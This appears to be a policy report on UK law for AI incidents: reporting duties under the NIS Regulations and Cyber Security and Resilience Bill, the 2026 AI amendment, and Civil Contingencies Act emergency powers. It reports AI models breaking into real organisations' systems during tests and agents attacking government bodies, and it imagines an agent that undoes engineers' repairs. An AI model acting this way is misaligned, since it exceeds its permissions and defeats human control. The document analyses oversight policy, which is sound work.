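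The main attraction of this definition is that developers do much of the thinking in advance. Ortega contrasts it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s definition, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harms, including deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Staff at an AI company who discovered late at night that a customer was using their model against a water treatment plant might have no water expert to ask whether serious harm was plausible. With a national security case, they could compare the event with claims the company had already written down. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid both missed threats and unnecessary alarms.

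Ortega admits that a developer could reduce the number of incidents it had to report by making fewer claims. He or she suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model "does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". This would close the loophole but make the definition less clear, because deciding whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk takes much the same judgement as deciding whether it could plausibly lead to serious harm. The definition therefore works best with specific claims, which are also the ones a developer has the most to gain by leaving out.

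The proposal also leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. The developer would probably want a higher standard than the agency would. No UK law requires developers to write national security cases, so Parliament would have to create that duty before it could use the cases to define an incident.

### What the NIS Regulations require now, and what the Bill would change

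The UK's cyber security rules already include a duty to report incidents. Under regulation 11 of *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, an operator of an essential service must report any incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of that service. It judges the impact by the number of users affected, how long the disruption lasts and how large an area it covers. The operator must notify its sector's regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and the regulator then passes the information to GCHQ. Cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines, except for small firms, must notify the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) within 72 hours where feasible, according to the ICO's *Report a NIS incident*.

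These rules leave out many incidents. The *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* define an incident as an event with an "actual adverse effect" on the security of networks and systems, and an operator must report it only if it harms the service itself. In a committee debate on 10 February 2026, Narayan gave MPs two examples of incidents that an operator would not have to report (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026): a criminal stealing confidential data without interrupting the service, and a hostile state breaking into a water company's network and waiting for the right moment to cut off supplies.

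The Bill would replace this with a two-part test, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). An incident would include any event "capable of having" an adverse effect on the operation or security of a system. Most operators, though, would have to report an incident only if it had affected their systems and had caused, or was likely to cause, a significant impact in the UK. That impact could include damage to the confidentiality or integrity of data, so both of Narayan's examples would probably be reportable.

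The first report, due within 24 hours, would contain only the operator's name, the service concerned and brief details. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would receive reports at the same time as the regulator, instead of waiting for the regulator to pass them on.

Data centre operators would have a broader duty. They would report to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and to the NCSC, and would have to include incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Narayan said the authorities needed to know about near misses in this sector because the economy depended so heavily on data centres. This requirement is the closest the Bill comes to the way aviation regulators work. However, the duty concerns events that could affect the data centre's service, the systems it relies on or the country in some other significant way, and an operator that rents space and power to an AI company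 may not know what the company's models are doing.

Industry groups worried that firms would report too much. The trade body techUK pointed out that almost any phishing email is "capable of" causing a significant impact at a badly defended company. Narayan replied that an unsuccessful phishing email would not be reportable, since it would be unlikely to have such an impact. That is a good answer for most operators, because the second part of the test removes trivial cases. It is less convincing for data centres, where an event would count if it could have had a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, proposed removing the words "could have had" from the data centre duty, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Her amendment would have made the duty clearer but excluded most near misses.

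Part of the uncertainty arises because nobody has yet set the reporting thresholds. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, a professional body for cyber security specialists, told MPs that without them firms might report too much and overburden the regulators. The government promised to consult on thresholds for each sector and put them in later regulations. This would let the thresholds differ between, say, a hospital and an airport, but it also means Parliament is being asked to approve a duty without knowing exactly when it would apply.

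Firms also complained of duplication. The banking trade body UK Finance told the committee that many of its members already reported cyber incidents to several authorities. The Conservatives proposed that ministers publish plans for a single reporting channel within a year. Narayan sympathised but called the timetable unrealistic, and Allison Gardner, a Labour MP who had worked on an NHS service linking several regulators, said its problems were still being fixed after three years. A single channel would be particularly helpful in an AI emergency, when the few engineers who understood the system would be needed to contain it and would not have time to file several reports on the first day.

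Confidentiality is harder to settle, because reports are useful partly as warnings to others. Under the Bill, a regulator or the NCSC could share information with other regulated organisations to prevent similar incidents, but would have to remove anything confidential or commercially damaging to the operator that reported it. Without this protection, operators might conceal more for fear that rivals would read their reports. But if an AI agent failed at one power company in a way that could recur at another, the second company would need to know which model was involved and what it had done, and the first might have promised the supplier to keep those details secret.

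Most developers of AI models would still have no duty to report. In August 2026 Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and large language models, which suggests that the wording was unclear. At the Commons second reading, the minister had defended the Bill's narrow scope by saying that the government chose to focus on essential services whose failure would pose an "imminent threat to life" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*). By that reasoning, the rules should cover a water company but not an AI developer, even if the developer's model caused the water supply to fail.

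### Amendment 6

Some MPs tried to make better use of the reports that essential services would send anyway. The idea came from PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development and submitted evidence to the Bill committee in January. It was concerned that operators would classify an incident by its effects, such as the number of people who lost power, and not by its cause. If an AI system failed in an unfamiliar way, nobody would recognise the failure as part of a pattern, and the same model could fail again elsewhere. AISI has the expertise to spot such patterns, but PauseAI UK argued that the Bill gave AISI no way to get the data.

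PauseAI UK proposed two changes. Operators would have to consider new kinds of AI failure when judging whether an incident was significant, and their reports would include details of any AI system involved. The NCSC would then have 72 hours to pass relevant technical information to AISI. The group argued that voluntary arrangements were not enough, saying that Google DeepMind had released a model in 2025 without giving AISI prior access. This example shows that AISI cannot rely on companies to give it everything it wants to see, but it concerns testing before release and does not show that companies conceal incidents.

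Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who had asked about the risk register, tabled amendments in almost the same words. Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, moved them on 5 February. Narayan refused them, saying that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give undue priority to one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Spencer withdrew the amendment.

The part about AISI returned as amendment 6 at the report stage on 16 June. The amendment would have required the NCSC to share technical information with AISI within 72 hours whenever the NCSC considered that an incident materially involved "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". MPs voted down three other proposals that day, according to Valerie Vaz's account of the UK Parliament debate. Amendment 6 did not come to a vote and made no further progress in the Commons.

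Narayan's objection was stronger against the February package than against amendment 6. The earlier amendments would have changed what operators had to report, and so could have given AI failures more weight than equally serious failures of other kinds. Amendment 6 would only have required one part of government to share information with another, and would have changed nothing for operators.

The June version would also have achieved less than its supporters hoped. It did not require operators to say whether AI was involved, so the NCSC would sometimes have had to work that out itself. More importantly, the NCSC could not have passed on incidents that nobody had reported. The government returned to the subject in October 2026, proposing an amendment on AI incidents in essential services.

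### Would any of these rules have caught the 2026 incidents?

Two disclosures from summer 2026 offer a practical test of these proposals. In July, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in a similar way.

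The table compares the main definitions. It includes the OECD's because others could base a reporting duty on it, although the definition does not oblige anyone to report.

| Rule or proposal | What counts | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS Regulations, essential services | Significant impact on the continuity of the service | Operator to its regulator | 72 hours |
| The Bill, most essential services | An effect on systems, with an actual or likely significant impact in the UK | Operator to its regulator and the NCSC | 24 hours, then 72 |
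| The Bill, data centres | As above, plus events that could have had a significant impact | Operator to Ofcom and the NCSC | 24 hours, then 72 |
| Apollo Research | Any event that weakens a claim in a national security case | Developer to a government agency | 24 hours |
| OECD | An event that could plausibly lead to serious harm | No duty | None |

The current rules would not have required Anthropic to report, because developing and testing a model is not a service they cover. If one of the three organisations had been a British water company, it would have had to report the intrusion only if it had significantly disrupted the water supply. Under the Bill, the company would also have had to report an intrusion that was likely to have a significant impact. A brief intrusion by a test agent might not meet that standard, especially once Anthropic had explained what happened and stopped the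 tests.

Victims may also not know about an incident, which is another drawback of relying on them to report it. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and tried to notify the organisations on 27 July, but reached only two of them. An organisation that has not noticed an intrusion and cannot be contacted will not report it, either within 24 hours or later.

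The broader duty on data centres would probably not have helped either. If the tests had run in a British data centre, the operator would have seen a customer using the computers normally. Amendment 6 would have made no difference unless one of the affected organisations had first sent a report to the NCSC.

Apollo Research's definition comes closest. A developer that had claimed its model would stay within its instructions would struggle to argue that the break-ins had not weakened that claim. But Ortega designed the system for models already on public release, and one of the three was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release, so it would have had no national security case to weaken. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for models they use internally, and the incidents are a good reason to include those models from the start. Anthropic would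 also have missed the 24-hour deadline if it had told a government agency when it told the affected organisations, three days after identifying the incidents.

CLTR's proposed duty to report serious incidents might not have covered the break-ins if Parliament had defined "serious" by the damage done. It plainly would have covered them if Parliament had defined the term by what an incident reveals about the models, since ministers later cited such incidents as evidence of a growing risk. A duty meant to give early warning would therefore need to cover unauthorised access by an AI agent even when the agent does little harm.

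The government did not need a developer's report to learn of one incident, because AISI was running the test in which it happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI staff will be present for only a small fraction of the tests that developers carry out, however, so AISI's own testing is not a substitute for a duty on developers to report incidents.

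Even a well-drafted duty would have left one incident unreported for months. Anthropic discovered in August, while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, that its July search had overlooked a set of test runs with internet access. These runs included a fourth break-in, from January. Every deadline in the table starts when somebody becomes aware of an incident, so none would have started until August. Ortega leaves open how actively developers should look for incidents, but without some duty to check their records, a company that looked less carefully than Anthropic would have fewer incidents to report.

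## The government's 2026 measures on AI incidents in essential services

In February 2026, Narayan refused to single out AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because the Bill was "technology-agnostic". In October, the government tabled its own AI amendment. It would let officials investigate AI incidents in essential services, and it could apply to the companies that make the models, including those based abroad. Published descriptions of the new powers mention inspections, tests and sanctions, but no duty on developers to report incidents.

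### Why ministers changed course

The most likely reason is the behaviour of AI agents over the summer. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament about several incidents in which agents had done things their operators never intended. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described growing pressure on the government to legislate. Agents made by American companies had reportedly carried out cyber attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, saying that AI companies were failing to "act responsibly".

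Some of the pressure came from Parliament. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that AI developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk. The committee thought that whoever is best placed to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so. It was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but the argument also applies to emergencies, because a hospital can restrict what an AI agent has access to but cannot retrain the model.

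Narayan did not want a separate AI bill, and said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued there that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, but training is not forbidden and is unlikely to be a crime.

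Narayan's copyright argument, even if correct, would apply only to models trained in the UK. The photo agency Getty Images dropped part of its case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, because there was no evidence that the training took place in the country. A British water company can buy an AI agent from California, and British law on training will not make that agent safer. Amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill let Narayan address AI in use without writing a new law on how companies develop it.

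### What Narayan announced on 12 October

In his written statement of 12 October, Narayan said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He said the government would use AI more to find flaws in its systems, and officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He also said ministers were considering changes to the Bill so that operators of essential services would understand "AI cyber and loss of control risks" better and be better protected against them.

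The Cabinet Office announcement published the same day described loss of control as a risk in which autonomous AI systems "evade human oversight". This fairly broad description would cover an agent that hid a change to a hospital database from its supervisor, even if an engineer could switch the agent off in seconds. Such breadth is sensible in a rule about learning from incidents, since minor evasions may give warning of worse ones, but it would make the description a poor trigger for drastic emergency action.

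Narayan gave three examples of what the changes might cover, including finding ways to identify and report near misses. For instance, a hospital's scheduling agent might try to alter patients' prescriptions without permission and be stopped by the hospital's access controls. Under the Bill as it stood, the hospital would probably not have to report this, because only data centre operators would have to report near misses. But if the same agent tried this at a hospital with weaker controls, patients could get the wrong drugs.

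Another was reducing "AI-driven risk across organisations". Narayan did not define the phrase, but it probably refers to the danger of many organisations depending on the same model. Suppose 20 hospital trusts each run different software, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is about an 18% chance that at least one trust will fail (1 − 0.99²⁰), but almost no chance that all 20 will. If all 20 instead use agents built on one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables every agent, the average number of failures per year is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that all 20 fail together. Hospitals usually cope with a failure by sending patients to their neighbours, which would not work if the neighbours had failed too.

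A regulator that deals with one operator at a time could miss this risk, because each trust might have a sensible contract, a good supplier and a tolerable chance of failure. Somebody would have to know which models the trusts were using and assess the combined risk, preferably across sectors, since a power company might be using the same model.

The last example was making sure that AI incidents "can be properly understood", so that organisations can share the lessons and prevent further harm. The government addressed this in its amendment a week later.

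Narayan said that ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators "who would need to deliver them". He did not include AI developers in this list, which suggests that on 12 October he expected most of the work, including any reporting of near misses, to fall on hospitals and utilities. In remarks quoted by the Cabinet Office, he asked developers to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he did not present this as a legal requirement.

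### The amendment of 19 October

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again. A consultation with industry would follow, as would secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers Parliament has given them. So Parliament would have to approve the power before firms were consulted on the details.

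*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the powers more fully. Ministers would have wide discretion over when to inspect an AI company, test its systems or make it run its own tests. A company that refused could face sanctions. Smith was criticising the clause and so had reason to stress how far it could go, but these are the powers an investigator would need.

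Suppose an AI agent helping to run an electricity network disconnects a town on a January evening. The network operator knows what the agent did, because its systems recorded each command, but it may not know why. The developer may have changed the model the week before, or may have had similar complaints from customers in other countries, and an inspection could reveal either.

Investigators could test whether the agent was likely to repeat the mistake by giving the model the same instructions and sensor readings. AI models do not always respond the same way to the same input, so one test would prove little. If the agent made the mistake once in every 200 attempts on average, investigators who ran 50 tests would have a 78% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 600 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer could run that many far more easily than a regulator,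 which is a good reason for a power to make developers do the testing.

The tests would also have to use the version of the model that caused the blackout. Developers update their models often, so that version might be gone by the time investigators asked for it. The later regulations should therefore require developers to keep the version involved in an incident and the records of what it did. Otherwise a company could comply with every request and still leave officials unable to find the cause.

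Officials would also have to check what developers told them. Narayan's October statement included a plan to explore how British expertise in hardware could help outsiders verify claims about how AI systems are developed and run. That work is at an early stage. For now, if a company told an investigator that it had withdrawn a faulty agent from every customer, the investigator would have to rely largely on the company's word.

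The Bill covers harm to computer systems whether or not there is an attacker, so "AI cyber security incidents" can include accidents. The January blackout would count even if nobody had meant any harm. It is less certain that the Bill would cover an AI tool that gave doctors bad advice while every computer worked normally, although such a tool could injure as many people.

Telecompaper's description suggests a power to learn from incidents, which officials could use only after one had happened. Smith's suggests that ministers could inspect a company simply because an essential service relied on its model, even if nothing had gone wrong. If Smith is right, officials could look for dangerous behaviour that nobody had reported, but companies would have more reason to worry about how ministers would use the power. The regulations could ease that worry by setting out what must happen before an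 inspection.

Whichever reading is correct, these are powers to examine AI systems and not to switch them off, which ministers have refused to take.

### Powers over companies abroad

Smith's main objection is that the powers would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the developer could fall under the Bill as a "critical supplier", a firm that an essential service depends on. The same could happen if it used a product built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

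The Bill applied to foreign companies before the government added AI. The law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that it covers organisations that provide the listed services in the UK, wherever they are established. An American company that manages a British hospital's computers would have to follow the same rules as a British one. It would be odd to exempt the developer of an AI agent that does similar work there.

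The objection is stronger for developers only remotely linked to the essential service. A company that sells an agent to a power network knows who its customer is and can charge for the cost of complying. The developer of an open-weight model may never have heard of the power network and may have earned nothing from it. Officials would also need less from that developer, since they could download the model and test it themselves. Limiting the powers to developers that knowingly supply an essential service would therefore answer much of the criticism and, at least for open-weight models, would do little to hinder investigations.

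Ministers should also distinguish AI that is critical to an essential service from AI that the provider merely uses. For example, a model that decides when to open a water company's valves may be critical to the water supply, but one that writes its press releases is not. Without this distinction, almost every major developer would be a critical supplier, because almost every large organisation uses AI.

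Smith also fears that companies will respond by keeping their best models out of the UK. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. In the EU, which regulates AI more heavily, the figure was 11%. The UK depends on American and Chinese models and needs them for its own defence. In the week Smith wrote, researchers disclosed a flaw in PHP, a programming language used in an estimated 70% of websites. They had found the flaw with OpenAI's tools.

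These figures only partly support the concern. If the new powers raised the UK's rate to the EU's, companies would delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. Regulation may not explain the whole gap between the two, and the EU's rules on AI go well beyond investigating incidents in essential services. But the average doesn't show which models would be delayed. A few weeks' delay to a minor model would hardly matter, but the same delay to the model best at finding software flaws could leave British hospitals vulnerable after hospitals elsewhere had fixed their software.

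The government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Narayan said in October that ministers had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the US government to preserve AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. At the time, AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's newest models. A company that resented inspections might offer less of this access, but knowing that ministers could insist on an inspection might also encourage companies to co-operate early. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how often ministers used the power and whether the US government objected.

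Ministers could find it hard to enforce an order against a company with no staff or property in the UK. They would have more influence over one that earned a lot from British customers. The large American developers have the most to lose, so they would be more likely to obey than a small foreign company whose model had spread without its knowledge.

According to Telecompaper, alongside the AI amendment the government undertook to limit international information-sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would reassure developers worried about who might see their trade secrets. But if a faulty agent was in use in both British and Japanese power stations, British officials could not warn Japan by sharing information under the Bill.

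### How much scrutiny Parliament gave it

Smith complained that the government had tabled the clause "quietly", at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, and that Monday 26 October would probably be the only real chance to examine it. The timetable largely supports this complaint. MPs had finished their detailed work on the Bill in June. UK Parliament lists dozens of written submissions to the Commons committee, from organisations including Microsoft, Cloudflare and National Grid, all dating from February. The Lords committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power to make law reported on 21 July, three months before the AI clause existed.

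MPs had some say later, because both Houses must agree to any change, and the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But such debates come very late, and no committee hears witnesses first. Evidence from network operators and AI developers would have been especially useful for a clause that leaves so much to regulations. They could have told MPs, for instance, whether a developer could realistically keep every old version of its models.

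Ministers could reply that waiting would have been worse. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that the Bill had taken more than five years to develop. A separate AI bill would have had to wait behind other legislation while AI agents improved quickly. This is a fair defence of acting in October, but it is less persuasive as a defence of broad powers, since Parliament could have approved narrow ones just as fast.

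The promised consultation will let experts comment on the details, and Narayan committed to keeping Parliament informed during the Bill's passage. Neither is a substitute for scrutiny of the power itself. The consultation will come too late to address whether ministers should have the power, so it will only consider how they should use it.

### The complaint that it covers too little

Two parliamentary committees have instead criticised the law for doing too little, though neither was writing about the AI clause. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the law did not target the people who create AI systems, and that no single body co-ordinated AI regulation. Martin reported that on 16 November the Lords National Resilience Committee called the UK "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks by hostile states. The committee said the Bill fell short and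 asked ministers to extend cyber security regulation to more organisations.

The AI clause partly addresses the Joint Committee's concern because it could apply to developers, but only through their connection to an essential service. If an agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a British supermarket chain, a university and a council, officials might have no right to inspect its developer, because being attacked would not make any of those organisations an essential service under the Bill. Oddly, officials might have that right if a power company happened to use the same model.

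The attacks on government bodies abroad raise a similar problem. If an agent attacked a British department that ran none of the services covered by the Bill, ministers could investigate their own systems but might be unable to examine the model. The government's programme for finding and repairing software flaws would make such an attack less likely to succeed, but it would not help officials find out why the agent attacked.

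For businesses outside the Bill, the main measure Narayan mentioned was a forthcoming National Cyber Action Plan, with a call for every organisation to take responsibility for its security. That may persuade more boards to pay attention, but they would still not learn about faults that developers had not disclosed.

There is a reasonable case for starting with essential services, because failures there are the most likely to become emergencies and the services already have regulators, reporting rules and staff who know how to use them. But those regulators mostly understand physical infrastructure, and few of their staff are likely to know how to test a frontier model. The National Resilience Committee asked ministers to ensure regulators had enough resources and capacity to enforce the rules. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, so regulators would probably have to call on it after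 a serious AI incident. AISI would then have to move staff away from testing new models, even though a fault in one model had just shown that testing was needed.

### What the think tanks asked for and what they got

The table compares the main requests about AI incidents with the government's measures.

| Request | Who made it | The government's measures |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to report serious AI incidents | CLTR | No new duty on developers among the reported powers; near-miss reporting under consideration |
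| A central capacity to monitor and investigate incidents | CLTR | Powers to investigate, tied to essential services and their suppliers |
| Access to a developer's model after an incident | Apollo Research | Powers to inspect companies, test platforms and order tests |
| Power to make all relevant developers improve their safeguards | Apollo Research | Not among the reported powers |
| Operators' reports that identify any AI system involved | PauseAI UK | Refused in February; ministers said in October that they wanted AI incidents to be better understood |

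The government has made the most progress on investigation, where the powers Smith describes are close to those Apollo Research wanted for an American agency. It has made the least progress on reporting by developers, which CLTR and others regarded as the starting point.

A power to investigate is of little use if officials do not know there is something to investigate. Under the Bill, they would usually depend on a report from an operator, which might not realise that an AI model had caused the failure. The developer might recognise the cause at once from its own records but have no legal duty to tell anyone. If the agent had failed harmlessly at a dozen companies abroad before it caused the January blackout, British officials could discover this during their inspection, after the town had lost power.

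The Bill's provisions for warning customers are slightly better. According to Business Quarter, data centre operators, managed service providers and certain digital service providers that had made a full report would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and keep them informed. A hospital could learn from its IT supplier that a fault there had affected the hospital's records. It might not hear from the developer of the AI model the supplier was using, because a developer would have this duty only if it also ran one of those services.

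Inspections could fill part of the gap if officials could inspect without waiting for an incident. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching its own test records, and officials with a right to inspect could ask other developers to run similar searches. But the officials would have to decide which companies to ask and what to look for. A reporting duty would give that work to the developers, who know their own systems best, and officials could then use inspections to check that developers were doing it honestly.

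## What emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could do

The inspection powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help officials find out why an AI agent had failed. To make a company disconnect the agent that same night, a minister would need a different power, probably Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which allows the government to make emergency regulations before Parliament has voted. No government has ever used it.

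### The tests ministers must meet

Ministers can make emergency regulations only if there is an emergency as the Act defines it. An event can qualify before anyone is harmed, if it "may cause" one of the listed harms, such as illness or disruption to health services, and the damage it threatens is serious. The event can also take place abroad, so an AI agent running on servers in Virginia could create an emergency in Birmingham.

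The regulations must also be necessary, but the existence of another suitable law does not always rule them out. Ministers can still use Part 2 if the other law might not be effective enough, if relying on it would risk serious delay, or if they cannot find out in time whether it applies. The last exception could be important for AI because most of the laws ministers might otherwise use predate the use of AI agents, and government lawyers could need days to decide whether one of them covered the case.

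Finally, the need must be urgent, and the effect of the regulations must be in proportion to the problem. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), a report on how ministers made decisions in the pandemic, counts necessity and urgency as separate parts of the "triple lock" and leaves out proportionality. This makes no practical difference, because ministers must satisfy all four tests.

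Normally the King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, through an Order in Council. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners can make them alone. The regulations must begin with a statement in which whoever makes them describes the emergency and declares that the regulations meet the tests and respect human rights. Judges could later examine whether that was true, and they can strike down emergency regulations, which they cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

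### What regulations can and cannot do

Emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could, as long as it is an appropriate way to prevent, control or mitigate the emergency. In an AI emergency, the most useful powers would probably be to:

- requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation;
- prohibit specified activities;
- require people or organisations to carry out particular functions;
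- let ministers or officials give orders, including spoken ones;
- set aside or change other laws;
- allow the deployment of the armed forces.

Ministers cannot use the regulations to conscript anyone, ban strikes, alter criminal procedure or amend the Human Rights Act. They also cannot amend Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, so they cannot extend the time limits it sets on the regulations.

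The regulations can create offences only for disobeying them or obstructing the people who enforce them. The maximum sentence is three months in prison and a level 5 fine. In Scotland that fine is £5,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company, but magistrates in England and Wales have been able to impose unlimited fines at that level since 2015. The cap on penalties may not matter much for machines in the UK, because if a data centre operator refused to disconnect a server, the regulations could let officials enter the building and do it themselves.

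The Act's requirement for regional co-ordinators fits AI emergencies badly. Ministers must appoint one for each English region that the regulations cover, and one each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland if the regulations apply there. This makes sense for a flood in Yorkshire, but a fault in software that every region uses would need one team that understood the software, and up to a dozen co-ordinators could get in its way.

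### How long the regulations last

A minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. The table shows the deadlines for regulations made on 1 February 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | Ministers make the regulations, which can take effect at once |
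| Tuesday 2 February | A minister lays them before Parliament |
| Friday 5 February | Last day for Parliament to meet if it was on a longer break |
| Monday 8 February | The regulations lapse at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved them |
| Tuesday 2 March | The regulations lapse at the end of the day, even with approval |

The two Houses can also cancel or amend the regulations at any time if both agree. Ministers can make new regulations each time the old ones lapse, without limit, but they must meet every test and win both votes again.

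A lapse does not undo what officials have already done. If they had destroyed the only copy of an AI model on 3 February, a vote against the regulations on 8 February would not bring it back. An order to keep a server switched off would end with the regulations, and the owner could then turn it back on. Ministers unsure of winning the vote would therefore have some reason to order deletion instead of a shutdown, which is a good argument for requiring officials to keep a secure copy of anything they delete.

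### An AI agent in banks and hospitals

Imagine that a British software company uses an AI agent to maintain a log-in system for banks and hospitals. On Sunday 31 January 2027, the agent starts locking staff out. Engineers restore their access, but the agent removes it again within minutes. By Monday morning, card payments are failing across much of England and hospitals in two regions cannot open patient records. Some copies of the agent run in a British data centre and the rest on rented servers abroad. The data centre's operator refuses to disconnect the machines because other customers use them too and might sue.

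| Test | Fact that meets it | What could weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Hospitals cannot see patients' records, and many people cannot pay for food | An outage of an hour or two might not threaten serious damage |
| Necessity | The operator has refused, and no other law clearly lets ministers overrule it | The operator changes its mind |
| Urgency | Hospitals are cancelling operations, and the agent is undoing repairs | Engineers contain the agent |
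| Proportionality | The order covers only the machines running the agent | Officials cannot tell which machines those are |

Necessity would be the hardest of these to judge. Most companies would probably help if a minister asked, and ministers would then not need an order. Once the Bill is law, ministers would also have to consider whether they could use its national security directions, since it would regulate large data centres. It may not be obvious whether national security covers an accident. If lawyers could not settle that by Monday afternoon, ministers could make regulations under Part 2.

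Ministers would first order the data centre's operator to disconnect the machines and leave them unaltered for investigators. The regulations could protect the operator from claims by its other customers, which it may have wanted from the start. Ministers could also order the software company to cancel the agent's log-in details, and require the developer's British staff to help. To help the hospitals, they could requisition spare computers and set aside any rules that prevented trusts from sharing patient records.

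None of these orders would stop the copies abroad. Ministers could tell British internet providers to block the rented servers, but the agent might rent others. In the UK, officials who could not find the right machines might want to cut power to the whole data centre, but an ambulance service might be using it to dispatch crews. Shutting it down could then endanger more people than the agent had, in which case the order would fail the proportionality test.

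### Companies with no UK presence

As with the Bill's inspection powers, ministers would struggle to enforce an order against a developer with no staff or property in the UK. Parliament can criminalise acts by foreigners abroad, and ministers could argue that emergency regulations can do the same because they can do whatever an Act can. The developer's lawyers would reply that the regulations must specify the parts of the UK in which they have effect.

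Winning that argument would achieve little. The company could ignore a fine. The threat of prison would be equally weak, because extradition treaties usually cover only offences that carry at least a year in prison, and the maximum under Part 2 is three months.

Ministers would have more success with people in the UK who dealt with the company. They could forbid British businesses to use its models or pay it, order internet providers to block its services, and seize any servers it owned or rented here. This would put pressure on a developer that earned a lot in the UK, but a general ban could spread the disruption to other customers, which might include hospitals that relied on a different, unaffected product from the same company.

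The government of the country where the company or its servers are based may be able to order a shutdown when British ministers cannot, so a quick phone call to that government could achieve more than the regulations. Part 2 of the Act would still be useful in the meantime for protecting hospitals and banks.

### Acting before any harm

If the government used Part 2 in February, the obvious objection would be that it had waited too long. Ministers could act earlier if an emergency was "about to occur", but how much earlier is uncertain.

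Under the Act, an emergency is a situation that threatens serious damage, so one can exist before any damage has happened. The Act also covers an emergency that is "about to occur", meaning a situation that does not yet threaten serious damage but soon will.

AISI might test an unreleased model and find that it can take control of an electricity network without human help. If the developer plans to release it on Friday and refuses to wait, ministers have a reasonable case for emergency regulations, because thousands of people will soon be able to use the model, some will probably misuse it, and Parliament is unlikely to pass a law in time. If the release is two months away, the case is much weaker because Parliament has time to act. If the developer has secured the model and has no plans to release it, the capability is worrying, but it is hard to say that an emergency is about to occur.

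Early warning can therefore make Part 2 harder to use. In March 2020, officials expected the pandemic to peak in about eight weeks. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they doubted whether a worst-case scenario that far away was urgent enough to use Part 2, and advised ministers to pass a bill instead. Ministers would get the same advice more often as AISI becomes better at finding dangerous models early.

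The 30-day limit causes a similar difficulty. Floodwater usually recedes within a month, but a dangerous model would still be just as dangerous. Ministers could renew a ban on its release, but the longer the ban lasted, the harder it would be to claim that Parliament had not had time to legislate. Ministers could probably keep a ban in place under Part 2 for a month or two.

The developer could also go to court and argue that it had lost a product launch because of something that might never happen. Judges would want to see the evidence. AISI's test results would be the best available, but the government might be reluctant to disclose them if they explained how to attack the electricity network.

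### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, without whatever safeguards the developer put around the original.

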